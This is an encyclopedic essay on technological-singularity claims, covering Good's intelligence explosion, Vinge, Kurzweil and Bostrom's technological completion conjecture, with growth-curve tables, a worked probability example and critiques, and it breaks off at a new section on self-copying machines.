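# Singularity claims of radical, escalating technological change, and whether such change is likely in the long run

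## What singularity writers claim and what they mean by radical change

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that earlier models of human affairs stop working. Writers who expect one usually claim that technology will alter basic features of the human condition, such as how long people live, how intelligent they are, and whether people or machines do the work. They usually also claim that each advance will make the next one come sooner or go further. The best-known candidate for such a technology is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Others are brain implants that raise intelligence, robots that build copies of themselves, computer models of particular human brains, and treatments that greatly extend life.

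In 1991 Mark Plus, who belonged to a circle of technological optimists called the Extropians, defined a singularitarian as a person who expects a singularity. The word later acquired a narrower sense, a person who works to bring about a good singularity. Someone may be a singularitarian only in the first sense, thinking a singularity likely without wishing to hurry it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, drew up a set of principles in 2000 for singularitarians in the narrower sense. That year he also co-founded an institute to speed up the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent.

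### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, and the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge thought in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

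The idea of machines overtaking people has a separate history. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Later writers quote Good's 1965 version, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent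 Machine*, expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess at the principles of later ones, which would all have ultraintelligent designers.

Even if a machine could design a better one, Good's argument does not establish how much better it would be or how long the work would take. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) objected that the easiest improvements come first, and each later one may require more intelligence and more labor. A runaway happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, for long enough to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's reasoning as explicit premises, and much of the modern dispute is about whether they hold.

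Vinge gave the singularity its present fame in a talk at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. For him the cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he saw four ways to get there:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
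- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only one of these routes is AI in the usual sense. Vinge suspected that the routes through people, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

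Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind would be like ours but faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at enormous speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. He did not treat any of this as certain. If single nerve cells compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, the machines of his day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off, and people would have very powerful computers but none that became aware.

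The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, shifted the emphasis to the speed of technology as a whole. He described the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but said growth rates would stay finite and would only look infinite to people as they are now. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would do a millennium's work in a year, and their inventions would include ways to become even more intelligent. Kurzweil conceded that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but he expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would grow out of human civilization and remain part of it. Bostrom noted that the steady acceleration Kurzweil described is more gradual than the transformation within days or months that Vinge allowed for.

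### Three schools and many meanings

Singularity writers differ enough that treating them as one group causes problems. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

Kurzweil's school is accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further progress, so people who judge the future by their own past expect too little change. In its strong form, it holds that progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school is the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will be strange in a way that better gadgets never made it.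 The strong form holds that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as it is. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence creates technology that increases intelligence, which then creates better technology. In the strong form, this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The loop need not involve only computers. The reference page on the singularity at LessWrong, a discussion site closely associated with Yudkowsky, also includes people with augmented brains or altered genes.

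The core claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the strong claims tend to clash. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable and assuming a pace that the intelligence explosion school thinks is far too slow. Evidence for one strong claim can therefore count against another.

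Of the three, absolute unpredictability looks hardest to defend. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose next move you could know only if you played as well as it does. But a spectator who can't predict any of its moves can still expect it to win. Bostrom made a similar point about a traveler whose position after five hours is predictable even though her position after one hour is not.

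Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Besides the three schools, he found writers who used the word for any technology that helps to improve technology, for the mere appearance of superintelligence, and for a shift to a new form of organization, as when single cells joined into animals. Others meant a crisis caused by growing complexity. A few meant the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers expect. The ninth meaning is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, find plausible. An argument that refutes one of these meanings often doesn't refute the others. Writers also disagree about whether the event would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and whether it would take days or generations.

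### What makes a change fundamental

Bostrom (1998) observed in *What is Transhumanism?* that most thinking about the future treats the human condition as constant. In this view, people refine their tools, grow richer, redistribute wealth and change their culture, but human nature stays the same. Singularity writers drop that assumption, and they have offered several measures of how large a change would have to be to count as radical.

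Vinge compares the change he expects to the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans test ideas in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such tests much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the other animals. This is an analogy, and he admitted that he had only analogies for what follows the singularity. A gap of this kind has opened before, but that gives no reason to think the next would be equally wide.

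Bostrom worked with a list. The basic features of the human condition, on his account, include whether Earth-originating life survives or spreads through the galaxy, whether human biology changes fundamentally, whether machine intelligence surpasses ours, how many people there are, and how good their lives are. He then set thresholds for what he called a posthuman condition, any one of which suffices:

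- a population above one trillion;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large fraction of people with mental abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
- near-complete control over sensory experience, for most people most of the time;
- psychological suffering becoming rare;
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these.

He called the definition vague and arbitrary, but one could check it. A trillion ordinary people with ordinary lifespans would meet it, so it does not require anyone's nature to change.

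Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on economic history to define transformative change. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it had. Changes also differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). Nuclear weapons are narrowly transformative because they permanently changed warfare but not most of daily life. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are transformative because they affected almost everything. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions count as radically transformative, because they changed the long-run trends in population, wealth and energy use. No single invention is known to have done this alone; both revolutions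 came from clusters of technologies combined with social conditions.

These yardsticks give different results. The industrial revolution is at the top of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, yet it crossed none of Bostrom's thresholds, even though he estimates that people now live perhaps three times as long as their Ice Age ancestors and are at least a thousand times more numerous. Vinge's comparison sets an even higher bar. Someone can consistently believe that AI will matter as much as steam and factories did and doubt that it will matter as much as the appearance of human beings.

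The line between fundamental and incremental change also blurs because small steps can add up to a fundamental change. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Seth Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) contrasted "technological transformation", which would put civilization on a fundamentally different course, with a status quo that already includes a good deal of progress. But they conceded that ordinary trends, compounded over centuries, would probably also lead to something very unlike the present. "Fundamental" therefore describes how far things end up from where they began, however long that takes.

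### Radical change without escalation, and the reverse

Radical change is change in the basic features of the human condition. Change is escalating when each advance makes the next come sooner or go further. Singularity writers expect both, but either can occur without the other.

Much longer lives would be a radical change but not an escalating one. Bostrom calculated that a person who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years, twice his threshold. Living that long would not in itself make the next invention arrive sooner. Long-lived scientists might build up more expertise, or they might defend old theories for longer, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

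Computing shows that technological change can escalate without being radical. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Throughout that time, people continued to be born, think and grow old in the usual way.

Machines could overtake people even if their progress never accelerated. Sandberg described a case in which human ability stays constant while machine ability starts very low and rises by the same amount each year. For a long time, the machines seem far less able than people. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability, and observers who have not followed the steady progress mistake it for a sudden leap.

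Escalation needs a loop in which the product of one round helps make the next. In Good's loop, machines design better machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides this loop into three: AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that runs the factories where the chips are made. Software has the shortest delays and factories the longest, so the speed of an explosion would depend on which loops AI had closed. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, concluded that very rapid growth is likely if skilled minds become cheap to copy, because the supply of skilled workers would no longer depend on raising and educating children.

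The table applies both tests to the main proposals.

| Proposed technology | What would change | Would it speed further change? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Machines would do the research, planning and invention that people do now | Yes, if it can design better AI faster than the design problems get harder, as Good supposed |
| Brain implants that raise intelligence | People would think beyond the present human range | Yes, if users design better implants; otherwise the gain comes once |
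| Self-copying robots | Production would no longer depend on the number of human workers | Yes in quantity, since copies make copies; in quality only if each generation is also better designed |
| Molecular manufacturing (building objects with atomic precision) | A wide range of goods could become cheap, which Baum and colleagues connect with food, energy and medicine, and also with weapons | Indirectly, through better computers, instruments and machine tools |
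| Brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain that does what the brain does) | Minds could be copied, backed up and run faster | Yes; Bostrom put the time to copy one at minutes or hours |
| Life extension | People could live for centuries | Little, or in an uncertain direction |

Whether a technology would bring radical change depends on which version of it one means. A brain implant that lets a paralyzed person control a cursor is an ordinary medical advance, because it restores an ability most people have. In 1993, Vinge distinguished such aids from enhancements to a healthy brain. He wrote that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, but that tapping the optic nerve at about a million bits per second would take an enormous web of electrodes and a detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding to what a healthy brain can do would be harder still.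 Similarly, a robot that assembles copies of itself from parts that people supply still depends on human labor. A robot economy that supplied its own parts and also built better factories would produce what some writers call an industrial explosion.

### Four shapes of growth

Arguments about escalation are often about the shape of a curve. Suppose some quantity, such as the output of an economy, starts at 100 and reaches 200 after 40 years. Four simple rules fit both figures but give different values after that.

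| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve (limit 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 60 | 250 | 283 | 400 | 273 |
| 70 | 275 | 336 | 800 | 315 |
| 80 | 300 | 400 | infinite | 360 |
| 120 | 400 | 800 | no value | 559 |
| 160 | 500 | 1,600 | no value | 740 |
| 240 | 700 | 6,400 | no value | 935 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here 2.5. In exponential growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the current size (X′ = gX, where X is the size, X′ its rate of growth and g a constant), so the doubling time stays fixed, at 40 years in this example. Kurzweil liked to explain exponential growth with the legend of the inventor who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Filling half the board takes about four billion grains, roughly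 the yield of a large field, and filling the whole board takes some 18 million trillion.

Hyperbolic growth is faster because the growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case, the gain is proportional to the square of the size (X′ = cX², with c another constant). The doubling times in the table then shrink from 40 years to 20, to 10, to 5, and so on. Together they add up to 80 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 80. Of the four curves, only this one has a mathematical singularity. Real economies cannot become infinite, and Sandberg read such a result as a sign that something outside the formula will take over before that date. It could be a shortage of resources or a new way of growing. The infinity is therefore a poor reason either to dismiss a hyperbolic model or to believe in infinite progress.

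An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a limit. Its growth rate depends on both its current size and the room left below the limit (X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the limit and r a constant). The S-curve in the table grows fastest around year 108, when it passes 500. Writers who equate the singularity with a coming slowdown mean this turning point.

An exponential and an S-curve look almost the same early on. The two columns differ by less than 4 percent in year 60, but by year 240 the exponential is almost seven times higher. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that growth has no limit. Even if there is a limit, it may be so high that human life changes radically long before growth slows.

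### Feasibility, timing and use

Every claim of this kind raises the questions of whether the technology is feasible, when it will arrive, and whether people would use it. Doubts that sound alike often concern different questions. The philosopher John Searle, who holds that a computer running a program can never think, denies that machine minds are feasible. Someone who says that nobody will emulate a human brain this century may still think it feasible. Bostrom asked skeptics to specify whether they mean that a technology will never exist or that it will not exist within 50, 200, or 10,000 years. He also noted that singularity writers conflate two beliefs, that the transition will be abrupt and that it will come within a few decades. These beliefs are independent, because an abrupt transition could be a thousand years away and a gradual one could already have begun.

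People may choose not to use a technology they have. Vinge thought competition would prevent such restraint, because every advance in automation brings so great an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument is strong for AI and self-copying factories, where a company or army that holds back loses ground to its rivals. It is weaker for operations on healthy people's brains, which require each patient's consent.

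## The argument from physical possibility and enough time

Bostrom's own case for radical change depends on no date at all. He argued that if the laws of nature permit a technology, and people keep doing science and engineering, somebody will develop it in the end. The argument has five steps:

1. The laws of physics permit technologies that would change basic features of the human condition.
2. People can reach at least one of them through steps that are each feasible.
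3. Research and development do not effectively cease before they get there.
4. Sooner or later, then, somebody obtains the capability.
5. People use it widely enough to change how human beings live.

None of these steps requires progress to speed up, so if they hold, radical change is likely in the long run even if it doesn't escalate.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom called the middle step of the argument the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom used "technology" to mean any useful knowledge that people can pass on, including methods and institutions. In this sense, the knowledge of how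 to build a tractor is a technology, and the tractor is its product.

The conjecture is about capabilities because several technologies may provide the same capability. Bostrom compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Funding one field rather than another changes the order in which capabilities arrive. A neglected capability still arrives eventually, either by a roundabout route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route take very little effort.

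He named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that even an endless effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. Someone can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, because they expect research to stop before it is complete.

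Bostrom limits the conjecture to "important basic" capabilities, while the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference page on a discussion site, states it for all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. The EA Forum's version is much easier to refute, since one trivial capability that nobody ever develops would be enough. Even Bostrom's narrower version is stronger than a believer in radical change needs. It covers all important basic capabilities, whereas his posthuman condition requires only one large change, such as a life expectancy above 500 years. The human condition could therefore change through one technology even if the conjecture failed for several others.

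To judge what is physically possible, Bostrom relied on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and derivations from established physical law to study systems that nobody can yet build. Bostrom thought this was probably the best method available, but conceded that its answers are sometimes disputed. Specialists still disagreed, for example, about whether molecular manufacturing is feasible.

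Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. Its use depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws in force at the time, individual choices and chance. A society could learn how to stop aging and then ration the treatment or forbid it. Bostrom preferred to write of technological "development" because "progress" suggests that things get better. The completion conjecture is therefore a claim about what people will be able to do, and predicting how they will live requires further argument.

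### Extinction, collapse, plateau or posthumanity

Bostrom sorted the possible futures into four families. In the first, humanity dies out and leaves no successors. In the second, civilization collapses and recovers endlessly. In the third, technology levels off permanently at or somewhat above its present state. In the fourth, humanity reaches a posthuman condition, suddenly or gradually. The less likely the first three are, the more likely radical change is in the long run.

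Extinction is the most serious alternative outcome. Bostrom reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to assign less than a 25 percent chance to existential disaster, meaning one that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cuts off its potential. He warned that published estimates may run too high because scholars who find the danger severe are more likely to write books about it. The estimates are also judgments that can't be checked against past cases, since there is no record of technological species going extinct.

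Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. For a worldwide cycle of collapse and recovery to continue forever, its cause would have to be delicately balanced, always strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including ones that had learned from earlier failures, but never strong enough to kill everybody. Bostrom thought such a cycle might last many millennia but would eventually end in extinction, a stable civilization or a posthuman condition.

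Over longer periods, civilization is less likely to keep cycling or standing still, because it would have to stay within a narrow band between extinction and a posthuman condition the whole time. Extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise. The probability that humanity has reached a posthuman condition at some point also rises, although a posthuman civilization might later fall back. Baum and colleagues likewise concluded that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical processes.

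### What could hold technology at a plateau

A plateau at today's level would mean that humanity had just reached its final condition, during one of the fastest periods of change on record. Bostrom illustrated how recent that change is by compressing Earth's history into one year. On that scale, farming began a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago. Economic growth could stop at any time, but something would have to cause it to stop. Bostrom calculated in 2007 that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100.

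A plateau at a somewhat higher level avoids this awkward coincidence, so Bostrom looked for something that could cause one. Physical law is an unlikely cause, because he saw nothing in it that rules out a posthuman condition or the technologies needed to create it.

Difficulty alone usually only delays a technology, because people can still develop it if they can divide the problem into feasible steps. Suppose that a technology needs a thousand advances, one after another, and each takes ten years. The work would take 10,000 years, so a prediction of results this century would be wrong, but people would still finish it.

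A difficulty could block a technology for good if people cannot divide it into smaller problems. Bostrom described an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors. Nobody could develop such a system by trial and error or test its parts separately. He cited two writers who had argued for barriers of roughly this sort. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that safety mechanisms often backfire because they add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that software development had already run into a complexity barrier.

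Bostrom replied that to keep humanity below a posthuman condition, barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route. This reply is convincing if the routes are hard for different reasons, but weaker if they share an obstacle. Implants and drugs that raise intelligence may both require a detailed understanding of how the brain works, so both might fail if that knowledge were out of reach. Brain emulation might still succeed, because Bostrom thought that good enough scanning and enough computing power could make up for a fairly limited understanding of the brain. A population of a trillion people would also meet his definition, and reaching it would not require understanding the brain.

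### Why steady growth must end

Many people expect the economy to keep growing by a few percent a year, without stagnation or upheaval. *This Can't Go On*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, argued that of these three futures, steady growth is the one that cannot last. At 2 percent a year, output doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, a shorter time than people have been farming, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Karnofsky estimated that our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms and that people could not travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would then have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

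Energy use would reach a limit sooner. Karnofsky cited a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would match the whole output of the Sun within about 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. So growth must eventually slow down, collapse in a catastrophe, or surge until it meets the limits.

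One objection is that the value of what people produce can rise without using more material, as when somebody writes a better song. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021), answered with absurdly generous assumptions. He supposed that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a whole year of such seconds. By his arithmetic, an economy growing 2 percent a year would reach even this total in about 9,150 years. (He overstated the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) Some 1,200 years later, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky acknowledged that this does not prove such growth impossible, but asked why anyone would expect it when the trend is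 only a couple of centuries old.

His argument refutes the assumption that the present pace is permanent, but it gives little help in choosing among the alternatives. He favored a surge over a gradual slowdown because growth has accelerated over the long run of history, a separate claim that rests on separate data. The argument also doesn't establish when a slowdown would begin. It could begin next year, or after a thousand more years of 2 percent growth, by which time output would be about 400 million times larger. In the second case, the economy would level off only after transforming the world. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responded to readers who told him to call them in a few thousand years. He said he tries to look at the charts as an observer billions of years old would, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun.

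### A worked example

A small chance, repeated often enough, can become a large one. Suppose that in each century people have a 5 percent chance of achieving some radical capability, and there is a 1 percent chance that extinction or something else permanently ends the effort. In the remaining 94 percent of cases, neither happens and the next century starts with the same odds. These numbers are arbitrary and only illustrate the argument.

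The chance of success in the first century is 5 percent. The chance of succeeding in the second is 0.94 × 0.05, because neither event may have happened in the first. Adding up all the centuries gives

0.05 + 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.94² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.94) = 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83

The probability of eventual success is about 83 percent, because one event or the other must come first and success is five times as likely in every century. If both chances were ten times smaller, this probability would be the same, but the first event would take about ten times as long to happen.

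| Centuries from now | Success by then | Permanent halt by then | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 73% |
| 10 | 38% | 8% | 54% |
| 20 | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| 50 | 80% | 16% | 5% |
| No limit | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Someone who thinks the technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving this century can hold exactly the same beliefs as someone who thinks it will probably arrive eventually, because the second estimate has no deadline.

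Extra time does not help if the feat is impossible. If there is a 20 percent chance that it is, the 83 percent applies only in the other 80 percent of cases, and the overall probability falls to 0.8 × 0.83, or about 67 percent. Failure is also evidence of impossibility, so ten centuries of unsuccessful research should raise an initial 20 percent estimate that the feat is impossible to about 30 percent.

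The weakest assumption is that the chances stay constant and that centuries are independent. Bostrom, discussing recurrent collapse, wrote that a cycle is certain to end at some point unless the chance of ending it shrinks toward zero fast enough. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption in the example at a time.

| Assumption | Success in the first century | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
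| Constant chances, as above | 5% | 83% |
| 20% chance that the feat is impossible | 4% | 67% |
| Chance of success is either 9% or 1% per century, with even odds on which | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of a permanent halt is 7% per century, close to Leslie's estimate for extinction | 5% | 42% |
| Risk of a halt disappears after ten centuries | 5% | 92% |
| Chance of success is 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 5% | 21% |
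| Chance of success halves every century | 5% | 10% |

The first century looks nearly the same in every row, so a century of experience would hardly help us distinguish these cases, yet the chance of eventual success ranges from 10 to 92 percent. The last two rows damage the argument most. In them, each generation finds the remaining problems harder and does not compensate with more researchers or better tools. Without any risk of a halt, success in the second-to-last row would eventually become certain, but reaching a 50 percent chance would take more than 50 million years. In the last row, the chance would stay at about 10 percent forever.

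Bostrom had reasons to expect the opposite pattern. Accumulating knowledge should raise the chance of success over time. He also thought the next few centuries might be a critical phase, after which settlements on other planets, or guidance by superintelligent machines, could make extinction much less likely. That would resemble the row in which the risk of a halt disappears.

Independence is doubtful too, since a political order that suppresses research in one century may well do so in the next. The two chances are also connected, because Bostrom expected the gravest dangers of this century to come from new technology. Designer viruses, advanced weapons and superintelligent machines could all wipe out humanity, and the research that raises the 5 percent chance may also raise the 1 percent chance. The worked example shows that low odds this century are compatible with high odds in the long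 run, but it does not show that the long-run odds are high.

### When an "if" turns into a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to sentences that open with a remote possibility and close with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the reader has forgotten the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". In his clearest example, Nordmann accepted that if people could ever abolish aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to killing, but he objected to accusing someone who doubts the research of complicity in murder.

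Nordmann found the same slide in reasoning in the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers. Patients who could not move were spelling out words at 2 bits per minute in 2002 and at 40 bits per minute in 2006. According to the minutes, communication might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that selecting letters by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts. A thought has meaning, and according to some theories of language, meaning exists between people rather than inside one brain. In that case, the improvement from 2 to 40 bits would not be progress toward transmitting thoughts.

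Nordmann also distinguished physical possibility, which covers everything that the laws of nature do not forbid, from technical possibility, which covers what people can build. This distinction matters for the second step of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom acknowledged that a possible technology might never be attainable, and he counted this as one of two ways the conjecture could fail. He responded with a general expectation that feasible steps exist, but for most of the technologies in question nobody has listed those steps.

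Nordmann's sharpest criticism concerned the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in a 2006 essay that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines would exist within 50 years. Nordmann took Bostrom to be arguing that because we cannot be sure, both are equally likely. He compared this to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He contrasted it with the response to global warming, where the public satisfied itself that the trend was real before debating what to do.

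Nordmann was right that not knowing whether a change will happen does not make the odds even. But the passage he attacked asks readers only to consider a possibility, and a small chance of an enormous change can deserve some preparation. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend a place for speculative work on similar subjects and warn that judging all of bioethics by its practical impact may restrict such work too much.

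The objection also has less force against the long-run argument than against urgent versions of it. A blog post titled *Against nanoethics* reports Nordmann's complaint that, as a citizen, he is asked to believe that humans will *soon* engineer whatever a few laws of nature do not rule out. The completion conjecture sets no date and states its condition explicitly. For the same reason, it gives people no reason to prepare now. That would require evidence about timing, which physical possibility does not provide.

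### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the same dispute from a political science perspective. They used the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society, and divided both believers and skeptics by how much certainty they claim.

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Transformation is likely if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) |
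| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully make such long-range predictions, or machines cannot be intelligent at all (the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Searle) | Long-range prediction is legitimate, but believers use the wrong rates or models (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position on the singularity has to answer, openly or by assumption, three questions that science cannot settle. Is intelligence possible without biology, and could we recognize it? Over what span of time are predictions sensible? Will innovation grow exponentially, continue at a steady pace, or stagnate? They concluded that believers carry a heavy burden because they need a favorable answer to all three, and that the strong version of the claim amounts to something like faith.

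This burden applies to anyone who predicts transformative AI soon, but it applies less to Bostrom's long-run argument. Even if Searle is right that only living things can think, people might still use biology to live for centuries or to raise their own intelligence. The completion conjecture also requires only that efforts to develop technology do not effectively cease, so a long period of slow growth would not refute it. Fisher and Severini overstate this requirement when they describe Bostrom as needing present trends in technology to continue indefinitely.

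His argument does worse on the second question. Boden preferred short- and medium-range predictions, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited an estimate of AI's effects to ten years. A ten-year forecast can turn out wrong in that time, and its author can learn from the error. But a century of failure could not refute a claim that something will happen eventually. As the worked example showed, repeated failure should lower a believer's confidence, but very slowly. The argument avoids the poor record of dated predictions by setting no date, which also makes it almost untestable.

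Fisher and Severini organized the third question by comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold other advances back. If innovations grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier, which they called a singularity world. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If bottlenecks grow faster, each advance is harder than the last and technology stagnates. They cited evidence that research productivity is falling, which would favor stagnation. In the worked example, the chance of success would rise from century to century in a singularity world and fall in a stagnation world. Bostrom's conclusion holds if progress is accelerating or steady, but could fail if technology stagnates.

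Forecasters who use S-curves, as skeptics tend to, can be as wrong about where growth will level off as those who assume it has no limit. Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini noted that about 92 percent of Americans were online by the time they wrote, and the figure was still rising.

### Could humanity refuse for good?

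Fisher and Severini also worried that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think a technology is bound to come will race to get it first, and their race may be what brings it. They wanted people to see the outcome as open so that governments and others could influence it. If it is open, people might also decide to stop, which would be a third cause of a plateau, besides physical law and difficulty.

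Bostrom thought such a decision would have to meet four conditions. Enough people would have to want it, even though research now seems unstoppable. It would have to cover the whole world, with no country or underground group carrying on. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or more. And enforcing it must not itself transform the human condition. If a government used mind-altering technology to remove the desire to invent, or watched everyone everywhere to prevent invention, the result might itself count as posthuman.

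The requirement that refusal be permanent is the hardest to meet, because bans, too, have repeated chances to fail. A worldwide ban with a 5 percent chance of breaking down each century would have only about a 60 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

A single world government could make refusal far more durable. In a shorter article, Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitors, and new methods of surveillance might protect it from revolt, so Bostrom thought a plateau was more likely to last than a cycle of collapses. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on LessWrong, describes Bostrom's later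 case for stronger global governance and surveillance to stop people from inventing a devastating technology. Institutions able to do that could also block technologies that are merely unwelcome.

Refusing to use a technology is in some ways easier than refusing to develop it. Nobody has to police every laboratory, and the people who decline may be a majority with ordinary reasons, such as religion, cost or fear of surgery. Whether they remain a majority depends on what the technology does for its users. Bostrom pointed to the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average. It has kept growing even though many members leave. A small group of users could likewise become the majority, without persuading anyone, if a technology let them multiply or live much longer than everyone else. A technology without such an advantage could stay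 rare indefinitely.

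## Designs for machines that build copies of themselves

Machines that build copies of themselves could in principle multiply faster than any human community. They also test Bostrom's long-run argument for radical change. The argument assumes that feasible steps toward such machines exist, and mathematicians and engineers have tried to list those steps.

### One description, used twice

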